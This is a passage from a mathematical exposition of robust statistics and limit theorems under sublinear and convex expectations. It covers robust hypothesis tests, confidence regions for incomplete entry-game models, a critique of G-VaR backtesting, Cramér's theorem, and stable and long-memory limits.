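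The test uses the h for which the upper probability of accepting a true θ₀ is 1 − α. For α = 5% and κ = 0.5, the formula for intervals gives h = 1.56, compared with 1.96 when the errors have mean zero. Greater uncertainty about the errors therefore makes the test reject more readily, the opposite of what a cautious statistician would want.

The reason is that the test controls the acceptance probability only under the most favourable model. Chen and Epstein note that the upper probability of wrongly rejecting θ₀ is typically greater than α. When κ > 0, this probability tends to 1 as n grows. If every error has mean −κ, the mismatch with the observer's centring drives the total away from 0, as described earlier, to about −2κ√n/σ after n observations. With κ = 0.5, σ = 1 and n = 100, the total is near −10, far outside the acceptance interval.

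A simpler test does control false rejections. It rejects θ₀ if the sample average differs from θ₀ by more than κ + 1.96σ/√n. Under every model, the average of the errors' conditional means lies in [−κ, κ], and the remaining noise is nearly normal with variance σ²/n. The probability of wrongly rejecting θ₀ is therefore at most 5% in the limit.

This test cannot reliably separate values of θ that are less than 2κ apart, but this limit comes from the data rather than the test. For example, if κ = 0.5, observations with mean 0.5 could come from θ = 0 with errors of mean 0.5, or from θ = 0.9 with errors of mean −0.4.

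### Detecting a signal

Tests can work well when the two hypotheses have no possible mean in common. Fu and Lang (2026), in *A Law of Large Numbers with Convergence Rate*, consider a receiver that must decide whether a transmitter is active. The receiver observes Y_i = ε_iX_i + η_i if the transmitter is active, where X_i is the signal, ε_i is random fading and η_i is noise, and only the noise otherwise. The transmitter receives feedback, so the signal strength can depend on the channel's history, though it stays within a known interval. The observations are therefore neither independent nor identically distributed.

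The receiver decides that the transmitter is active if the average of the squares Y_i² exceeds a threshold. Fu and Lang set the threshold at the lowest possible mean of Y_i² with a signal, minus a margin that shrinks as n grows. If fourth moments are finite, the margin is of order 1/√n. They prove that the upper probability of missing a signal is at most a chosen level p. If the weakest signal is stronger on average than the strongest noise, and the tails of the noise satisfy a mild condition, the upper probability of a false alarm falls exponentially in n.

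The explicit margin is too large for most uses. Suppose that the fading and the noise are normal with variance 1 and that the signal strength is between 1.5 and 2. The mean of Y_i² is then at least 3.25 with a signal and 1 without. For p = 5%, Fu and Lang's margin is about 808/√n, so the threshold exceeds 1 only when n is more than about 129,000. Since the variance of Y_i² given the past is at most 50, Chebyshev's inequality allows a margin of 31.6/√n, and the threshold then exceeds 1 after about 200 observations.

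### Observations without an order

Peng's independence and rectangularity suit data that arrive in sequence. But economists often have data from many separate markets, which have no natural order. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016) develop a method for this case in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models*.

Their leading example is a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone loses money. If both enter, firm i earns √θ − u_i, where the costs u₁ and u₂ are independent, uniform between 0 and 1, and known to the firms but not to the economist. If both costs are below √θ, which happens with probability θ, there are two equilibria, one where both firms enter and one where both stay out. Otherwise both stay out. The model is incomplete because it does not determine which equilibrium the firms play, so the probability that both enter can be anything from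 0 to θ.

Economists who use such models usually assume that outcomes are independent across markets, or at least that frequencies converge, even though they often say they want to assume nothing about how firms select an equilibrium. Epstein and colleagues object that someone who doesn't know how selection works in one market has no basis for saying how it is related across markets. Their set of models therefore allows any pattern of selection, including one that depends on the costs in all the markets. Reordering the markets doesn't change the set.

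For each model of this kind, the lower probability is a belief function. The lower probability of an event is the probability that every outcome the theory allows lies in the event. This makes the limit theorem simple. Suppose each experiment has outcome 0 or 1, and the theory forces a 1 with probability θ₁, forces a 0 with probability 1 − θ₂, and otherwise allows either. Let L be the number of experiments with a forced 1, and U the number in which a 1 is possible. The number of 1s lies between L and U under every selection, and some selection reaches each bound. So the lower probability that the frequency of 1s in n experiments lies between a and b is the ordinary probability that L/n ≥ a and U/n ≤ b.

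L and U are ordinary binomial counts, and the classical central limit theorem applies to the pair, with a two-dimensional normal distribution as the limit. *Central limit theorems for bounded random variables under belief measures* (Shi, 2015) extends this to any bounded quantity by replacing L and U with separate sums of its smallest and largest possible values.

The confidence region consists of all pairs (θ₁, θ₂) for which the observed frequency of 1s lies between

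θ₁ − c√(θ₁(1 − θ₁)/n) and θ₂ + c√(θ₂(1 − θ₂)/n).

For 95% coverage, c is between 1.955 and 1.96 when 0 < θ₁ < θ₂ < 1. If half of 400 outcomes are 1s, the region contains nearly every pair with θ₁ up to about 0.55 and θ₂ from about 0.45. It includes θ₁ = 0 with θ₂ = 1, since that pair allows any data. In the entry game, θ₁ is 0 and c is 1.645. If both firms enter in 30 of 100 markets, the region for θ runs from about 0.23 up to 1.

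Epstein and colleagues compared their region with two existing methods, which assume that frequencies converge. In one simulation, markets formed clusters. Within each cluster, all the markets with two possible outcomes had the same outcome. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated data sets in which each nominal 95% region contained the true parameters.

| θ₁ and θ₂ | Sample size | Robust region | Galichon–Henry and Andrews–Soares | Andrews–Barwick |
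|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 256 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 91.4 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 65,536 | 96.9 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 256 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 93.8 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 65,536 | 95.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 |

The robust region is slightly larger on average, but the difference becomes very small in large samples. The region is probably too cautious for an economist who has good reason to restrict how selection varies across markets. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) develops minimax tests for the same kind of model, using an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that Huber and Strassen proved in 1973.

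### Value at Risk

Value at Risk at the 1% level is the loss a forecaster expects the portfolio to exceed on only 1% of days. Peng and colleagues applied the G-normal distribution to daily share returns. Their version, G-VaR, sets the upper probability of exceeding the loss at 1%. If daily volatility can vary between 1% and 2%, the 1% G-VaR is a loss of 4.86%, compared with 4.65% under a constant volatility of 2%.

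To choose the variance interval, they first remove the correlation between one day's return and the next. They then compute the average squared return in every window of w consecutive days over the last 1,000 days. The largest average estimates σ̄², and the smallest estimates σ̲². This is a version of Jin and Peng's method with overlapping blocks.

The forecasts were tested on the NASDAQ Composite Index from February 1971 to June 2001. The comparison figures come from a 2006 study by Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella of GARCH models, in which today's volatility depends on recent returns. Each model assumes that the remaining randomness follows a normal distribution, a skewed t-distribution, or a skewed t-distribution with a correction for extreme losses. The table shows how often the actual loss exceeded the forecast.

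| Method | 1% target | 2.5% target | 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal | 2.23% | 3.92% | 6.21% |
| GARCH, skewed t | 1.20% | 2.72% | 5.12% |
| GARCH, skewed t with correction | 0.97% | 2.47% | 5.06% |
| G-VaR | 0.99% | 2.51% | 5.03% |

G-VaR's frequency of excess losses is close to the target largely because Peng and colleagues chose w to make it so, using the same returns on which they then evaluated the forecasts. This makes the superiority of G-VaR, which they call "truly astonishing", much less surprising. A fair comparison would choose w from the early years and count excess losses only in the later ones.

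The chosen windows also fit poorly with the theory. The range of volatility should not depend on which losses the forecaster cares about, but the windows are 350 days for the 1% target, 650 for 2.5% and 900 for 5%. Any two 900-day windows within 1,000 days share at least 800 days, so the estimated interval is usually narrow and the 5% forecast is close to one from an ordinary normal distribution. The statistical test in the comparison checks only the number of excess losses, so it would not detect a forecast that fails many days in a row during a crisis.

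Peng and colleagues report similar success for the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2018, again after tuning w. For the CSI 300, an index of Chinese shares, they found no window that met the target.

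## Do the results survive other criteria, heavy tails and dependence?

So far every model has been either in the set or out of it, nearly every step has had a finite variance, and the steps have been Peng-independent. Later work relaxes each of these assumptions. Some of the resulting limits are still normal or G-normal, while others are quite different.

### Penalties instead of a sharp boundary

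A maxmin decision maker takes every model in the set equally seriously and ignores all the others. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini axiomatised a more gradual rule, called variational preferences. Each model P has a penalty ρ(P) ≥ 0, which is zero for at least one model, and the person ranks an act f by

min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + ρ(P) }.

A model with a high penalty affects the ranking only if the act does very badly under it. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is 0 for models in the set and infinite for all others.

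Hansen and Sargent's criterion is another special case. It starts from one reference model and sets ρ(P) to θ times the relative entropy of P, which is the expected log-likelihood ratio of P to the reference model, taken under P. The minimum is then −θ·log E[e^(−u(f)/θ)], where E is the expectation under the reference model.

Changing the sign as before gives a convex expectation,

𝓔[X] = sup over P of { E_P[X] − ρ(P) }.

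It is monotone and preserves constants, but it need not be positively homogeneous, the property that Föllmer and Weber questioned. Peng's definition of independence still applies. In a sequence, the opponent now incurs a penalty at each step for the law it chooses.

Blessing and Kupper prove a central limit theorem for this setting. Suppose that 𝓔[aX] = 0 for every number a, and that rare large values contribute little to second moments. Then for every bounded continuous f,

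(1/n)·𝓔[n·f(W_n)] → u(1, 0),

where u starts from f and solves

u_t = 𝓔[½u_xx·X²] = sup over P of { ½σ_P²·u_xx − ρ(P) }.

Here σ_P² is the variance of a step under P. The right-hand side is called the generator of the limit. If every penalty is zero or infinite, the generator is G(u_xx) and the factors of n cancel, which gives Peng's theorem.

### Why the factors of n are needed

Suppose a step of ±1 has no penalty and a step of ±2 has a penalty of 1. Then 𝓔[X²] = max(1, 4 − 1) = 3. The cross terms in S_n² have mean zero under every model, so for f(x) = x² the value with the factors of n included is exactly 𝓔[S_n²]/n = 3 for every n.

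Without them, each step contributes max(1/n, 4/n − 1) to 𝓔[W_n²], so the total is max(1, 4 − n). This is 3 for one step, 2 for two steps and 1 from then on. The total penalty for large steps grows with n, while the gain from using them does not. Li and Hu (2025), in *Limit theorems under nonlinear expectations dominated by sublinear expectations*, prove that, if all models have mean zero, only those without a penalty affect the unscaled limit. (More precisely, a model also counts if others with penalties tending to zero approximate it.)

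They also show that the penalties remain in the limit with a penalty of ρ/n per step. This scaling is natural if penalties accumulate over time and each step takes 1/n of the period. Li and Hu cite a 2025 paper by Blessing, Jiang, Kupper and Liang for the rate of convergence.

In the example, the equation is u_t = max(½u_xx, 2u_xx − 1), so the opponent uses the larger step only where u_xx exceeds 2/3. The opponent's choice now depends on the scale of f. For f(x) = 0.1x² the limit is 0.1, as if σ were known to be 1, and for f(x) = 10x² it is 39, close to the maxmin figure of 40.

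Blessing and Kupper also consider penalties that grow with a model's distance from a reference law of variance σ². If the opponent incurs a penalty of λ⁴ for adding noise of size λ, the equation becomes u_t = ½σ²u_xx + (u_xx⁺)²/16. The opponent adds more noise where u is more strongly convex and none where it is concave.

### The entropic case and Cramér's theorem

Blessing and Kupper's central limit theorem does not apply directly to Hansen and Sargent's criterion. If X has mean zero under the reference model and is not constant, log E[e^(aX)] is positive for every a ≠ 0, because the opponent can shift the mean at a finite cost. But the classical theorem already gives the limit. If u is bounded and continuous, so is e^(−u/θ), and therefore

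−θ·log E[e^(−u(W_n)/θ)] → −θ·log E[e^(−u(σZ)/θ)].

The penalised models still matter here without any factors of n. Shifting every mean by m/√n moves W_n by m, and the relative entropy is only about m²/(2σ²n) per step, or m²/(2σ²) in total. But changing the variance by a fixed amount gives a total relative entropy proportional to n.

Blessing and Kupper's theorem does apply if we allow only models with mean zero. Suppose that under the reference model each step has size 1 or 2 with equal probability, and take θ = 1. The generator is log(½e^(a/2) + ½e^(2a)), where a = u_xx. For f(x) = x², the scaled limit is 3.36, between the reference variance of 2.5 and the largest possible variance of 4.

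Averages need no restriction on the mean. Blessing and Kupper's law of large numbers is

(1/n)·𝓔[n·f(S_n/n)] → sup over x of { f(x) − I(x) }, with I(x) = sup over z of { zx − 𝓔[zX] }.

I(x) is, roughly, the smallest penalty of any model with mean x. For a sublinear expectation, I is zero on the mean interval and infinite outside it, which gives the maximal distribution. For the entropic expectation with θ = 1, the left-hand side is (1/n)·log E[e^(n·f(S_n/n))], and the result is Cramér's theorem, the basic theorem on large deviation probabilities.

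To obtain a probability from it, we let f approximate a function that is 0 on an event and very negative elsewhere. For example, the probability of at least 60% heads in n tosses of a fair coin falls roughly like e^(−In), where

I = 0.6·ln 1.2 + 0.4·ln 0.8 = 0.0201.

This is the relative entropy of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The exact probability for 1,000 tosses gives a rate of 0.0227 per toss, which approaches 0.0201 as the number of tosses grows.

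The same method applies to some sums of dependent terms. For example, if heads counts as 1 and tails as −1, and each toss is shifted by at most 0.1, by an amount that depends smoothly on the running average, then the probability that the average exceeds 0.2 decays exponentially at a rate of at least 0.0050 per toss. If the terms have only a finite p-th moment, for some p > 1, a different convex expectation gives a bound of order n^(−(p−1)) instead of an exponential one.

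### Criteria that are not convex

The α-maxmin rule gives weight α to an act's lowest expected utility and 1 − α to its highest. Peng's theorem gives the limits of both expected utilities, so it is enough when the rule is applied once, to the whole sum. Applying the rule step by step, working backwards from the last, requires another theorem, for a functional that is neither convex nor concave.

Li and Hu provide one. Their expectation Ẽ only has to be monotone, preserve constants and satisfy

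Ẽ[X] − Ẽ[Y] ≤ Ê[X − Y]

for some sublinear expectation Ê under which the steps have mean zero and uniformly small tails. The limit of Ẽ[φ(W_n)] solves u_t = G̃(u_xx), where G̃(a) is the limit of n·Ẽ[aX²/(2n)]. If Ẽ is not convex, the existence of this limit is an extra assumption.

The step-by-step α-maxmin rule meets these conditions. The variance in the limiting equation is ασ̲² + (1 − α)σ̄² where u is convex and ασ̄² + (1 − α)σ̲² where it is concave. With step sizes 1 and 2 and α = 0.75, these variances are 1.75 and 3.25, so the person behaves like a maxmin decision maker with the narrower variance interval [1.75, 3.25]. With α = ½, both variances are 2.5 and the limit is an ordinary normal law. The value of |W_n| then tends to 1.26, compared with 1.20 when the person applies the rule once to the whole sum.

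Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth ambiguity model puts weights on the models and averages a concave function ψ of their expected utilities. If σ is unknown but the same at every step, the classical theorem gives the limit for each σ, and the person's dislike of ambiguity still matters in the limit. If the uncertainty is fresh at every step and the person works backwards, the effect of that dislike disappears in the limit, because the models' expected utilities for a single step differ only by terms of order 1/n and ψ is almost a straight line over such a short range. With equal weights on σ = 1 and σ = 2, the limit is again the normal law with variance 2.5. This follows from Li and Hu's theorem when ψ is exponential, since their inequality then holds.

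### When finite variance is not enough

For independent steps with a single law, W_n converges to a normal law exactly when the mean is zero and the variance is finite. Zhang (2019), in *The convergence of the sums of independent random variables*, found the corresponding conditions for a set of models:

- The upper expectation of min(X², c) stays bounded as c grows.
- The upper probability that |X| ≥ x, multiplied by x², tends to zero as x grows.
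- If we cut X off at ±c, its upper and lower means tend to zero as c grows.

Under a single law, finite variance implies the tail condition. The condition means that even the largest of the n steps is small compared with √n when n is large. The earlier example, with steps of ±k that each have probability 1/(2k²), violates the condition because the product in the condition equals 1 at every whole number.

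Zhang's conditions are weaker than the usual assumption that Ê[(X² − c)⁺] tends to zero as c grows, which affects the variance interval in the limit. Suppose that under the k-th model, |X| equals 2^j with probability 1/(k·4^j) for each j from k + 1 to 2k, with either sign equally likely, and that X = 0 otherwise. Each of the k sizes contributes 1/k to the variance, so every model has variance 1. The tail condition holds because x² times the probability that |X| ≥ x is at most 4/(3k) under the k-th model, and only models with large k reach large values.

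The limit is still G-normal with variance interval [0, 1]. By choosing a very large k, the opponent can make nonzero steps so rare that W_n almost certainly stays at zero. In Zhang's theorem, one therefore calculates the variance interval from min(X², c) and only then lets c grow.

Zhang also proves a converse. If W_n converges in distribution to some ξ whose tails satisfy the second condition, then all three conditions hold and ξ is G-normal. He asked whether tightness of ξ would be enough, suspected not, and remarked that a counterexample would be hard to find.

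The set of all laws with mean zero and variance at most 1 is one. Under every model, W_n has mean zero and variance at most 1, so its law is in this set. Conversely, the opponent can give W_n any law Q in the set. If Q has variance 1, we run a Brownian motion until a stopping time at which its position has law Q. Given the path so far, the variance of the final position moves continuously from 1 to 0, though it may rise along the way. We record the Brownian position when this variance first reaches (n − 1)/n, then (n − 2)/n, and so on down to 0. The n successive changes in position have mean zero and variance 1/n given the past, and their sum has law Q. The same method works for smaller variances.

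W_n therefore has the same distribution as a single step for every n, so it converges trivially, and the limit is tight by Chebyshev's inequality. But the upper probability that |W_n| ≥ 10 is always 1%, far too high for a G-normal variable with σ̄ = 1.

### Infinite variance

If the probability that |X| exceeds x falls like x^(−α) for some α between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. A few of the largest terms then dominate the sum. Under a single law with mean zero and regular tails, S_n/n^(1/α) converges to an α-stable law. For α = 1.5 and n = 10,000, the divisor is about 464, compared with √n = 100 when the variance is finite.

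The limiting path moves by jumps. Upward jumps of size λ occur at a rate with density k₊·λ^(−1−α), and downward jumps at a rate with density k₋·λ^(−1−α). As Li and Hu note, Bayraktar and Munk first proved a robust version of this theorem, in 2016. In one dimension, the opponent chooses the intensities k₊ and k₋ from a given set, and the limit solves

u_t = sup over F of ∫ [u(t, x + λ) − u(t, x) − λ·u_x(t, x)] F(dλ),

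where F is the measure with the chosen intensities.

If φ is convex, the bracket is never negative, so the highest intensities are always the worst case. Suppose α = 1.5 and k₊ = k₋ can range from 1 to 2. Doubling the intensity multiplies the limiting variable by 2^(1/α) ≈ 1.59, so the upper expectation of its absolute value is 1.59 times the lower one. For other φ, the worst-case intensities depend on u at every point a jump could reach, whereas the worst-case variance in the G-heat equation depends only on the curvature of u at the current position.

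Jiang, Hu and Liang (2025), in *Probabilistic approximation of fully nonlinear second-order PIDEs with convergence rates*, restate a universal theorem they had proved with Peng. Each term is a triple (X_i, Y_i, Z_i). The sums of the X_i, Y_i and Z_i, divided by √n, n and n^(1/α) respectively, converge jointly to the value at time 1 of a nonlinear Lévy process. Such a process has stationary, Peng-independent increments and may jump. The opponent chooses the variance, drift and jump measure together, so turbulent periods can have both higher variance and more frequent jumps. Peng's two limit theorems and the α-stable theorem are special cases.

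The theorem needs much more detailed assumptions about the tails than Peng's does about the variance. When Z is multiplied by a small factor s^(1/α), its effect on the upper expectation of a smooth function must equal s times the supremum of jump integrals, up to an error negligible compared with s. All the models must share one known α, and only the jump intensities may be uncertain. If α were uncertain too, no single power of n would be the right scaling for every model.

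The original proof used weak convergence and gave no rate. Jiang and colleagues obtain explicit rates by treating the theorem as the convergence of a numerical scheme, as Huang and Liang did for the central limit theorem. They have to handle all three parts together because the opponent's choices are linked and the equation does not split into separate equations.

Convergence can be slow even with a single law. Suppose Z is symmetric and |Z| exceeds x with probability x^(−α) for every x ≥ 1. The limiting process has jumps of every size, but every rescaled step has size at least n^(−1/α). For a smooth test function, the missing small jumps typically cause an error of order n^(−2/α) per step, or n^(1−2/α) over n steps. The total error shrinks at rate n^(−1/3) for α = 1.5 but only at about n^(−0.05) for α = 1.9.

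### Steps with memory

Peng-independent shocks ε_i can also produce dependent terms, most simply Y_i = ε_i + ε_{i−1}. Every shock except the first and last enters the sum of the Y_i twice, so the rescaled sum converges to a G-normal variable with variance interval [4σ̲², 4σ̄²], where σ̲² and σ̄² are the bounds for one shock. Independent terms with the same distribution as Y_i would give half these variances. Gu and Zhang list earlier theorems for terms that are independent when more than m places apart, and for weighted sums Y_i = Σ a_j·ε_{i−j} whose weights a_j have a finite total.

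Their own theorem covers weights that fall too slowly to have a finite sum. The weights a_j are approximately a constant times |j|^(−β) for large |j|, with β between ½ and 1. The constant may differ between past and future shocks, and may be zero for one of them. The shocks need only satisfy Zhang's three moment conditions. The divisor is now n^H, with H = 3/2 − β. If β = 0.75, then H = 0.75, and the typical error of an average shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many observations.

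In the limit, the sum of the first nt terms becomes

∫ f_t(x)·σ_x dW_x,

where W is a Brownian motion running over the whole time line and f_t(x) is the total weight that a shock at time x has in the terms up to time t. The opponent chooses each volatility σ_x from [σ̲, σ̄] after seeing the earlier shocks. Gu and Zhang prove that the upper expectation of any bounded continuous function of the rescaled path converges to the supremum over these choices. If σ̲ = σ̄, the limit is a multiple of fractional Brownian motion, the classical limit for sums with long memory.

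The limit of the final sum alone is still G-normal. As x increases, the integral for t = 1 accumulates with volatility f_1(x)·σ_x. If we measure time on a clock that runs at speed f_1(x)², the volatility is σ_x, and the G-heat equation applies. The variance interval is [κ²σ̲², κ²σ̄²], where κ² is the integral of f_1(x)². The earlier formulas for tail probabilities therefore hold once we multiply σ̲ and σ̄ by κ.

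The path as a whole is not a G-Brownian motion. Old shocks affect later terms, so its increments are not Peng-independent, and even the volatilities chosen before time 0 matter. For a payoff that depends on the path at several dates, the opponent can no longer find the worst volatility from the current position alone and must also track past shocks.
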